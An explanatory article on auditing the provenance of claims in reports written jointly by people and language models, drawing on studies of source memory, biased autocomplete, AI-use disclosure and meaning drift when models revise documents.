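# Auditing the Provenance of Claims in Analyses Written Jointly by Humans and Language Models

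## What it means to ask where a claim came from

Auditing the provenance of claims means tracing the statements in a document back to whoever or whatever supplied them. This has become harder since people began to write reports with language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and produce new text on request. Suppose an analyst at a clinic has written a report with a language model, and the report contains the sentence "Missed appointments fell by 18 per cent after the clinic began sending text reminders, which suggests that the reminders caused the fall."

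A reviewer can ask who wrote that sentence, who contributed its claim, and what supports the claim. One answer usually covers all three questions when one person does all the work, but the answers differ when a model is involved.

Suppose the analyst counted missed appointments in the booking records, arrived at 18 per cent and typed a clumsy note, which the model turned into the first half of the sentence. The model chose the words, but the finding is the analyst's and the booking records support it. For the second half, the analyst asked the model what might explain the fall, liked its suggestion that the reminders were responsible, and typed it out from memory. The analyst wrote those words, but the idea came from the model, and its only support so far is that the fall came after the reminders. Further down the page is a statement that the fall was steepest among patients under thirty.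 The reviewer checks it against the records and finds it correct, but nobody on the team remembers adding it. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, describes the same situation from the view of a coauthor who comes across an unfamiliar sentence, wants to know who requested it, and finds no answer in the document.

In August 2026, two newspapers applied different standards to opinion pieces produced with AI. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write a piece for the *Wall Street Journal* attacking the US Treasury Secretary. Paul Gigot, who runs the paper's opinion pages, replied that what mattered was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument", as Peck reported in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). Earlier that month, the *Financial Times* had put a note on a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, because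 AI had condensed his longer draft and the paper's code forbids AI in the writing process. Gigot's rule about arguments is harder to enforce than the *Financial Times*'s rule about words. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs, that the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

### Terms

A *claim* is a single statement in a report that a reader could accept or reject, considered apart from its wording. The clinic sentence contains two claims: missed appointments fell by 18 per cent after the reminders began, and the reminders probably caused the drop. An auditor has to separate them because each has its own history and support.

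*Textual authorship* concerns who produced the words that express a claim, while *claim origin* concerns who first contributed its substance, whether the human, the model, or both. Rajendhran and colleagues make the same distinction, between "prose provenance" and "idea provenance". To test it, they had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 stories in person from outlines of AI-generated stories whose text they never saw. Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI wording, flagged 8 per cent of the new stories as AI. IdeaLens, which the team trained on paraphrased outlines to respond to ideas, flagged 68 per cent. Pangram flagged 100 per cent of the original AI stories and IdeaLens flagged 96 per cent. The sample is small and fiction differs from a clinic report, but the results show that the tools were measuring different things.

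A *hybrid claim* is one whose substance comes partly from the human and partly from the model. For example, the analyst may have noticed that the fall began in the week the reminders started, and the model may have added that patients without a mobile number should then show no fall. If the report argues from both points, neither contributor supplied the whole argument. The mathematical paper *Who Wrote This?* (2026), by Schnell, documents such a case. Schnell asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty, and suggested a link to Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. He then checked the literature the model cited, removed or corrected claims, and reorganised the argument, with further rounds of AI criticism and human revision. Labelling a conclusion with that history "human"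 or "AI" would be almost useless. Rajendhran and colleagues, whose own detector gives only those two answers, concede that it is unclear how finely to divide the credit after people and models have repeatedly revised each other's ideas. It is more useful for an auditor to record the parts of a hybrid claim than to attribute the whole claim to one contributor.

*Drift* is a change in what a text claims, or how firmly, that builds up over revisions without anyone deciding on it. In the clinic sentence, "suggests" is a hedge, which marks the claim as less than certain. To make the sentence read more smoothly, one revision might replace "suggests" with "indicates", and the next might change the claim to "the reminders caused the fall". The text would then state a conclusion that the analyst never reached and nobody asked the model for.

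A single editing pass by a model can change what a text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays from 2021, together with a human expert's feedback, and asked for several kinds of revision. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, removed the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but that America was still not ready. A writer checking only the punctuation could easily approve these changes.

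### How a language model takes part in writing

A model can suggest ideas or objections for the writer to choose from, draft a whole passage from a short request, expand a few points into paragraphs, or polish a passage the writer has finished. It can also work as an agent, opening the file and making changes itself, whereas a chat assistant only returns text for the writer to paste in.

People divide the writing with a model in different ways. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. Some asked it for arguments, and some wrote a first paragraph and had it finish. Others asked it to review their draft or write the entire essay. Twelve of the 55 refused to have it generate their essay. At work, editing seems to be the most common use. In a study summarised by Harvard D3, a digital research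 institute, writing made up 40 per cent of work-related messages to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of the writing messages concerned existing text.

The kind of help a model gives does not settle where a claim came from. The self-driving-car essay shows why polishing does not guarantee that every claim is the human's. Expansion makes this even less certain. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), which calls claim origin "insight provenance", raises the case of a reviewer who gives a model a few critical points about a scientific paper and gets back a full review containing one more. When a model drafts a passage, every claim in it may still be the human's if the request was detailed enough to contain them all.

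Retyping a model's suggestion completely hides the model's part in it. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of design patterns for AI writing tools, notes that writers may want to adopt an idea while rejecting its phrasing. The tool in that study showed that a suggestion came from AI while the writer decided whether to accept it, but left no mark of that origin in the final document.

Agents also make the volume of revisions a problem. Xiao describes a paragraph that the author drafts, hands over for proofreading, thinks about rewording, sends back for a citation and finally has shortened. Each request had a purpose and a version of the text before and after it, but the reader sees only the final version.

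### Why origin matters after everyone has approved the text

Even if the clinic's analyst has read every sentence of the report and approved it, a reviewer has reasons to ask where the claims came from.

One reason to ask where a claim came from is to learn whose expertise supports it. "The reminders caused the fall" is better supported when it comes from a manager who has run the booking desk for ten years and knows that nothing else changed that spring. A model that has seen only a summary of the figures can contribute the general knowledge that reminders often work. Both may produce the same sentence, but approving the model's version does not make it a judgement based on the manager's experience. In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) call the approver's position "procedural ownership", meaning that the worker prompted, reviewed and accepted the text but lacks the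 kind of authorship that would survive scrutiny. Their text is a proposal for a research workshop and argues the point without measuring it, but the distinction fits most office approvals fairly well.

A reviewer also needs to know whom to question. If the reviewer asks "Why the reminders, and not the new booking system?", the manager may have an answer ready, but someone who approved the sentence because it sounded plausible will have to start investigating. Asking the model again produces new text, which may have little to do with how the first text was produced. Responsibility is a separate matter, since a person can accept it for claims they did not originate, as Schnell does for the whole of his paper. Reviewers seem to care more about who originated a claim than about the writing process. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 readers about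 a tool that displays traces of AI help inside a text. The teachers wanted detailed traces, while the academic reviewers, seven senior doctoral students, wanted little process detail and put the intellectual contribution first.

Where claims came from also affects whether they count as independent evidence. Suppose a second analyst, at another firm, also concludes that the reminders caused the fall, and that each analyst, working alone, would reach that conclusion 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. One analyst's conclusion then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and two independent conclusions multiply them by 16. A reviewer who began at even odds moves to 80 per cent after the first report and to about 94 per cent after the second. But if both analysts took the explanation from a single model answer that is as reliable as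 one analyst, the second report adds no evidence and the reviewer should stay at 80 per cent.

Using two different models may not restore the missing independence. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same 86 essays. All the models shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, while the students' own revisions moved it in different directions. The essays covered a single topic, and the result does not show how often two models make the same factual mistake. Still, it gives an auditor reason enough to ask whether two models' reports are independent before counting them as separate evidence.

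The last reason to ask where a claim came from is that the answer helps a reviewer with limited time decide what to check first. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a reader who learns that a definition came from AI and decides to cross-check it. Across 90,000 outline items, Rajendhran and colleagues' detector gave high AI scores to ideas that cited numbers or methods without the context needed to check them, or that claimed more than their evidence supported. It scored ideas as more human when they named sources a reader could look up or discussed downsides. These are tendencies in a detector's scores, so they can guide the order of checking but cannot settle whether any one claim is sound.

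### The case for ignoring origin

There is a respectable argument that it should not matter who thought of a claim if the claim is true and the evidence supports it. In the lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, Karl Popper imagined someone demanding the source of one of his assertions. He replied that he had merely guessed and that "origins or pedigrees have in any case little bearing upon truth", and he thought it better to criticise the guess.

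The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave this distinction its standard modern form by separating the "context of discovery", how someone arrives at an idea, from the "context of justification", the grounds for accepting it. The essay *On Reichenbach's Distinction Between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"* notes that the distinction drew extensive criticism in the twentieth century, which it sums up as the charge that Reichenbach was one-sided and underrated what the two contexts have in common. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports a blunter argument for separating a text's origin from its quality, made by the journalist Joe Weisenthal during the Druckenmiller affair. Weisenthal observed that underlings wrote op-eds for prominent people long before AI, and said the only question likely to last is whether the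 writing is good or bad.

This argument is right about the 18 per cent figure. Anyone with the booking records can recompute it, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model calculated it first. The argument also helps prevent the mistake of discounting a sound claim because a model supplied it.

The argument for ignoring origin is weaker for the claim about cause. Part of the support for that claim is what the manager knows about her clinic, so a reviewer who ignores where the judgement came from also ignores some of the evidence. Similarly, agreement between analysts supports a claim only to the extent that they reached their views separately. Following Popper's advice to criticise the claim itself also takes time. A reviewer who could test every statement in full might be able to ignore where most of them came from, but few reviewers can do that.

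### Evidence an auditor can use

An auditor who wants to establish a claim's origin or support has four kinds of evidence. The first is testimony, meaning what the writers say they contributed. It is easy to collect and often the only evidence available, but Xiao cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), in which people misremembered after a week whether ideas and text had come from AI. The second is a provenance log, which doesn't depend on memory because it records each edit, prompt and model output during writing. It can show who inserted a sentence and when, though Imteyaz and colleagues doubt that any log can reveal whether a framing was really the person's, or whether the person could defend it. The third is evidence links, which connect a claim to the passage, data or calculation that supports it. They help an auditor judge whether the claim is well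 supported, but may not show where it came from. The fourth is the finished text, from which an auditor can try to infer origin when no log exists. Rajendhran and colleagues ran their detector on Druckenmiller's op-ed, and it estimated a 98.3 per cent probability that the ideas came from AI, above its decision threshold of 86.3. They add that this is a model's prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece.

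## What writers remember and notice about the model's contribution

The easiest way to learn where a claim came from is to ask the person who wrote the report. To answer correctly, the writer must have noticed what the model contributed, still remember it when the auditor asks, and be willing to report it. Researchers have tested all three conditions, and each can fail even when the writer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

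### How people work out where a memory came from

People can remember an idea without remembering where they got it. Psychologists distinguish *item memory*, which is memory for the idea itself, from *source memory*, which is memory for its origin. The clinic's analyst may clearly recall the explanation that text reminders reduced missed appointments but be unsure who thought of it.

According to the source monitoring framework, the leading account of source memory, people infer where a memory came from using its features, such as what they saw or heard, when and where it happened, how they felt, and what mental work they did. The analyst would probably credit the explanation to themselves if they remember working it out from the booking records, and to the model if they remember reading it in a chat window. Once such details fade, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar an idea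 feels or how easily it comes to mind.

People are more likely to confuse two sources when both produce similar material. *The AI Memory Gap* cites an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying out sentences from the experimenter. They later confused the sources of much of the material. A language model creates similar conditions. Its text is fluent and on the writer's topic, it often appears inside the writer's document, and the writer can edit it immediately.

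In experiments, people have been more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own after improving it, but not after imagining it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead, in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, had people come up with ideas, then imagine some of them, think of improvements to others, and hear others again. The participants later had to recall only their own ideas. A single round of improvement can triple the number of ideas wrongly claimed, and two rounds can raise it as much as thirteenfold. Paying people to avoid the mistake did not remove the effect. Perfect and Stark, in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, describe a proposed explanation in which improving an idea feels much like having one, so people later confuse the two. An analyst who works a model's suggestion into a paragraph is doing much the same thing as the participants who improved ideas.

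### A memory test with a chatbot

For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people in the US and UK work on eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. For each problem, participants gathered five ideas, each one to three keywords long, and then a sentence about each idea. They came up with half of their 40 ideas and wrote half of the sentences themselves, and took the rest from a chatbot. Each participant worked with all four combinations of human or AI idea and human or AI sentence.

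About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. They did not see the keywords again. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Their item memory was good: they recognised 87 per cent of the sentences they had worked on. Their source memory depended heavily on how they had divided the work with the chatbot. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

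| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Model | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Model | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Model | Model | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants were worst at identifying an idea's source when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. They named the right source for only 37.7 per cent of those ideas, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

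A likely reason is that they inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence. They had only the sentence in front of them, and if they remembered writing it, they could easily conclude that the idea was theirs too. That reasoning fails when the idea and the sentence have different sources, which would explain why people who used the chatbot for both steps did better than people who used it for one. Writing a sentence about the chatbot's idea probably also made the idea feel like their own, as improving other people's ideas did in the earlier experiments.

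Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, so Zindulka's team used a statistical model to separate guessing from memory. They estimated that participants who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its idea 39 per cent of the time and the source of its wording 62 per cent of the time. Part of this difference is probably because participants saw the sentence without the keywords.

An auditor can also use the table to estimate how far to trust a writer's answer. Suppose a writer has put 200 ideas into their own words, 100 of them originally the writer's and 100 the model's. If the writer's memory is like the participants', the writer will claim about 92 of their own ideas and about 62 of the model's, so only 60 per cent of those 154 claims are correct. The writer will credit the model with about 46 ideas, and 38 of those answers, or 83 per cent, are correct. An admission that the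 model supplied an idea is therefore fairly good evidence, while "that was my idea" only raises the probability that the idea was the writer's from 50 to 60 per cent. This applies to the clinic's analyst, who typed out the model's explanation from memory. When the model wrote the sentences, the same calculation gives 76 per cent for "that was my idea", so the claim is more believable in that case.

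Asking writers how sure they are does not solve the problem. At the end of the test, participants overestimated how many sources they had got right, on average by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. A person who was right about 70 per cent of the ideas would therefore have guessed about 78 per cent. Confidence in single answers was no more reliable in the case that mattered most, chatbot ideas that participants had put into their own sentences. Their average confidence there was 80 out of 100, and it was almost the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

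Ordinary report writing differs from this experiment in ways that could make memory better or worse. A few keywords about ocean plastic are easier to forget than a finding about one's own clinic. Fewer than one in ten participants guessed that the second session would test their memory, and none could look back at their chats, as an analyst usually can. But participants who used the chatbot could only paste its text and delete parts of it, while people at work also rephrase what a model gives them and combine it with their own notes, which should make the sources harder to separate. The experiment used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and tested memory a week after a single session, whereas an auditor may arrive months after a report is finished. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold in an office. The finding that people remember sources less well in mixed work is easier to believe, because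 it agrees with the older research on improving other people's ideas.

### Influence that writers do not notice

Writers cannot report a contribution they never noticed. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an autocomplete assistant that the team had instructed to favour one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them.

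In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then reported two more experiments, both preregistered, with 2,582 people in total. They again used autocomplete that favoured one side. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

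In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, about 24 words at a time, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position afterwards than those who wrote without help. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the effect did not come only from reading new arguments. About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of the model's words, and their opinions shifted too.

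In the other experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each of them wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the biased suggestions. Opinions moved towards the model's position, while the control group's did not change.

About three-quarters of the participants with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had affected their thinking or arguments. Some may have been right, since the half-point shift is an average and the assistant may not have influenced everyone, but a participant's denial doesn't show whether the assistant influenced that person.

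In the second experiment, telling people that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, made no difference to how much their opinions shifted. Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which gave people making medical decisions the percentage of an AI's recommendations that were wrong. When the message stressed the risk of error rather than the AI's accuracy, people followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions and picked up less of its bias. The general warning about bias may not have helped because an essay on the death penalty, unlike a medical recommendation, can't be checked as right or wrong.

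In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence gets into a text. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and played back a recording of each session so that people could comment on particular moments. Whenever a suggestion appeared, many stopped working out their own next point and asked themselves whether they agreed with it. If they did, they often kept it, then changed the wording or added an experience of their own. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". They felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One participant denied any influence, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. But some people who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, and so still wrote about a topic the assistant had chosen.

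Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. When the team counted only the words participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete responds to what the writer has already typed and often suggests a topic the writer would have raised anyway. However, the experiment randomly assigned participants to the positive or the critical assistant. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

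A writer's agreement with a claim is therefore weak evidence of who contributed it. The clinic's analyst may sincerely believe that the reminders caused the fall, but only because the model suggested it. A record of who typed each word would not reveal this. The size of the effect in everyday work is uncertain, because these teams deliberately made their assistants one-sided and measured opinions soon after the writing. Nobody has shown that an ordinary assistant shifts a factual finding by a similar amount. But even a neutral assistant can suggest an explanation before the writer has thought of one.

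### Reluctance to credit the model

Some writers know that a model wrote their text and still put only their own name on it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited one that GPT-3 had drafted, chose one from three AI drafts, and received one they could not change. They posted all four on a website with a blank field for the author's name. Participants mostly said the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI, but for each type of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author.

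How people are asked to name the author seems to matter a great deal. In a second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and chose its author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them (74 per cent) credited the AI. In the first study, 7 of 30 people (23 per cent) credited the AI for a postcard they could not change. The two studies used different participants and differed in other details, so the menu may not explain the whole increase. People in the second study also posted a card they believed a human ghostwriter had written, and 79 of the 96 credited someone other than themselves for it.

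Many participants did not regard not mentioning the AI's help as dishonest. In the first study, 17 of the 30 thought that labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory, and some compared the AI to any other tool. Both studies date from 2022, before most organisations had rules about this, and writing a postcard involves little responsibility. A person signing a clinic report has more reason to disclose the AI's help, and also more to lose.

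Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found that people's willingness to disclose their use of AI depended more on stigma and workplace customs than on whether the work felt like theirs. Some respondents feared that a bare "AI" label would make colleagues think they had contributed nothing, and preferred to explain what they had used AI for. The feeling of ownership was a poor guide to who had supplied the content, because people felt that work was theirs when they had directed it, even if they could not have done it without AI. One respondent, who had given up writing children's books for lack of illustrations, felt great pride in the pictures that AI had made possible. The survey drew on the researchers' own contacts, most of them heavy users of AI, and only 64 people described at least one task, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than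 of how common those reasons are.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked people to judge hypothetical cases of AI-assisted writing as either readers or writers. Readers considered disclosure necessary more often. When the writer in the case had not used AI very deliberately, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. An explanation that enters a report through an autocomplete suggestion is one such case, so writers may feel the least need to mention the contributions that readers most want to know about.

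### What a disclosure statement is worth

Scientific papers are useful for studying disclosure because many journals now require a statement about AI. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1 per cent, disclosed AI help with writing in their methods or acknowledgements. *Lexical Diffusion* reports that 28 of 633 articles (4.4 per cent) published in one ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026 did so. These counts don't measure undisclosed use, but some authors admit to it in surveys. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17 per cent of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. A missing statement is therefore very weak evidence that nobody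 used a model.

Authors who disclose AI use mostly report the milder uses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts proofreading and editing at about 80 per cent of disclosures and text generation at about 3.5 per cent, a ratio of roughly 23 to 1. In a Springer Nature survey, 28 per cent of researchers said they had used AI for editing and 8 per cent for producing drafts, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The sample of disclosures was small, and the survey asked about researchers' use in general rather than about particular papers, but the gap between the ratios is large enough to suggest that authors disclose editing more readily than drafting.

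Some disclosures are too standard to be evidence about the paper they appear in. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same disclosure in unrelated computer science papers, including an assurance that the authors had developed all the research concepts, ideas and analyses. That assurance covers the origin of every claim in a paper, yet authors appear to have copied it from one another.

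Even a more careful statement can be of little use to an auditor. Bhat and colleagues disclose that they used ChatGPT to look for related research, used Claude and ChatGPT to refine and streamline the manuscript, and wrote and finalised all the text themselves. This is more specific than many disclosures, and there is no reason to doubt it. But it describes tools and tasks for the paper as a whole, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a particular interpretation in the discussion began with an author or with a model.

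An auditor can therefore give more weight to a statement that the model contributed a claim than to a statement that it contributed none. The auditor should normally believe an analyst who writes "the model suggested that the reminders caused the fall", since people seldom credit a model with their own ideas and have little to gain by doing so. If the analyst writes "I used AI only to improve the language", the auditor learns something about the analyst's intentions but still does not know where each claim came from. An honest analyst may have forgotten some of the model's suggestions and never noticed others.

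### Getting better answers from writers

An auditor can get better answers by asking about particular claims and listing the model among the possible sources, since far more people credited the AI in Draxler and colleagues' second study, where it was a listed option. It also helps to ask separately who thought of the claim and who worded it, because an analyst asked "Did you write this?" may say yes about a sentence whose idea came from the model. When chats or earlier drafts still exist, the writer should look at them before answering, as the participants in *Reactive Writers* watched their own sessions.

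Employers and journals can remove some of the reasons writers don't disclose their use of AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals seldom explain how disclosure will affect their judgement of a paper, so authors may fear that admitting AI use will lower their score. Many journals also require disclosure when AI revises or edits a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and authors may not be able to tell the two apart. A form that asks writers to describe what they did would suit the people in Wei and colleagues' survey, who were more comfortable explaining their process than accepting a label.

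The most useful change is to write down a claim's origin when it enters the report. *The AI Memory Gap* recommends that writers annotate their drafts, save intermediate versions, and note where ideas came from as well as which text the AI wrote. For the clinic report, one line would be enough: "Reminders as the cause: suggested by the model on 3 March, not yet checked." A provenance log can record the exchange automatically, but a note can also cover a suggestion the analyst read and later typed in different words.

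Reflection may also help people assign credit more fairly. In an experiment with students, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compared ordinary use of ChatGPT with use that included reflection. Reflection halved the average score on an index of self-serving attribution, from 0.42 to 0.21. The index covers how students explained their right and wrong answers, so the result does not show that reflection helps people remember the source of an idea.

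Even a note made at the time leaves out any influence the writer did not notice. Writers can limit that influence by writing before they consult the model. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after putting down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. If the clinic's analyst had typed "down 18 per cent, cause unknown" before opening the chat, an auditor would know that the explanation came later and could look for it in the chat.

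## How claims change when a model revises a text

Suppose the clinic's analyst types "down 18 per cent, cause unknown" before opening the chat. An auditor then knows the original claim. But the analyst may later have a model reorganise the report, shorten it, polish it and prepare it for a sceptical board, and each version can differ a little from the one before.

Researchers have measured four kinds of change when a model revises a text. The model can lose or corrupt content, change how certain a claim sounds, shift the text's overall position, or withdraw a claim the writer made.

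### Lost and corrupted content

Any useful edit changes a document, so it is difficult to test whether a model has preserved the document's content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of instructions that undo each other. In one pair, a model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can count any difference as damage without asking an expert to write a correct answer.

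Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, fiction, recipes and computer code. For each field, the team wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 per cent of the score, and the tips 20 per cent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams leaves it unchanged. Each test ran for ten round trips, or 20 edits. Every edit started from the previous result, and nobody corrected mistakes. The table gives the average scores of four of the 19 models, where 100 means a perfect reconstruction.

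| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The averages combine very different results across fields. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 98 per cent or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse on ordinary language, which makes up most of a clinic report, than on code.

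GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 per cent after the first round trip. If every round trip did the same proportional damage, ten would leave 0.943¹⁰, or about 56 per cent. It actually scored 71.5 per cent, so later rounds did less damage than the first, and the last one lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Differences between documents may explain part of this. If half the documents never lost anything and the other half kept 88.6 per cent of their content each time, the average would still be 94.3 per cent after one round trip, but about 65 per cent after ten. Later rounds also repeated some earlier edits, since most document sets had fewer than ten pairs of instructions. The score kept falling when the team extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60 per cent.

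Single documents also decline less smoothly than the averages suggest. In some round trips a model did almost no harm, and in a few it lost 10 points or more at once. These large failures caused about 80 per cent of the total damage. By the end, 55 per cent of GPT 5.4's runs and 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had included at least one. An auditor with saved versions of a report should therefore look for one or two bad revisions rather than a little damage in each. The damage from weaker models was mostly deleted content, while the damage from the strongest was mostly content that remained but was now wrong. Such errors are probably harder to spot than deletions, since a reader may notice a missing paragraph but has no reason to suspect a figure that looks normal.

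GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits it scored 91.4 per cent on documents of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and 59.9 per cent on documents of about 10,000. Irrelevant files supplied alongside the document also lowered its score, from 77.8 to 71.5. Letting the model open files and run code did not help, at least with the simple tools the team provided. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting or merging, caused more errors than local changes. For the clinic's analyst, asking a model to restructure the report is probably riskier than asking it to fix a sentence.

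Nobody checked the documents between edits in the test, so it overstates the risk for an analyst who reads every version. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, describes the benchmark as a stress test rather than a measure of overall ability, and adds that finished products can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialised tools. The scores are also out of date, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models for which no results appear to be public. The tested version of GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o and scored almost five times as high, so current models probably do better than the table suggests.

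For an auditor, asking a model whether two versions of a document say the same thing appears to be a poor substitute for comparing them with specialised programs. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4 and also tested several simpler measures of similarity. None of them explained more than a quarter of the variation in the specialised programs' scores.

### Changed certainty

A revision can keep every fact and still make the text sound more or less sure of them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this *certainty distortion*. If c is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then each original and its rewrite have a difference

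δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain and negative when it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs for which δ is not zero.

Nobody can measure c directly from a text, so the team had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judge which of two texts sounded more certain. The team did not tell the model which text was the original, and had it judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. When the two judgements were opposite, the team counted the pair as unchanged.

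People often disagree about such comparisons. The team asked 129 people to judge pairs from a set of 240, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical participant did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. This is a reason to trust it for averages over hundreds of sentences, but not for judging any single sentence. The same applies to a single human auditor, who may think "indicates" is clearly stronger than "suggests" while a colleague sees no difference. It is safer to record that the word changed than to record only that the claim became stronger.

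Five models, most of them small, rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Even when asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 per cent of the radiology sentences. In one radiology report, a doctor had offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, but Qwen3, a small open model, presented it as the explanation in its paraphrase.

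Rewriting the scientific sentences as news caused more distortion, up to 75 per cent. The models may partly have been imitating journalists, who also drop hedges, but by the same measure only 24 per cent of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings were distorted. The comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information and aims.

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But the smallest GPT model raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific sentences, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology reports.

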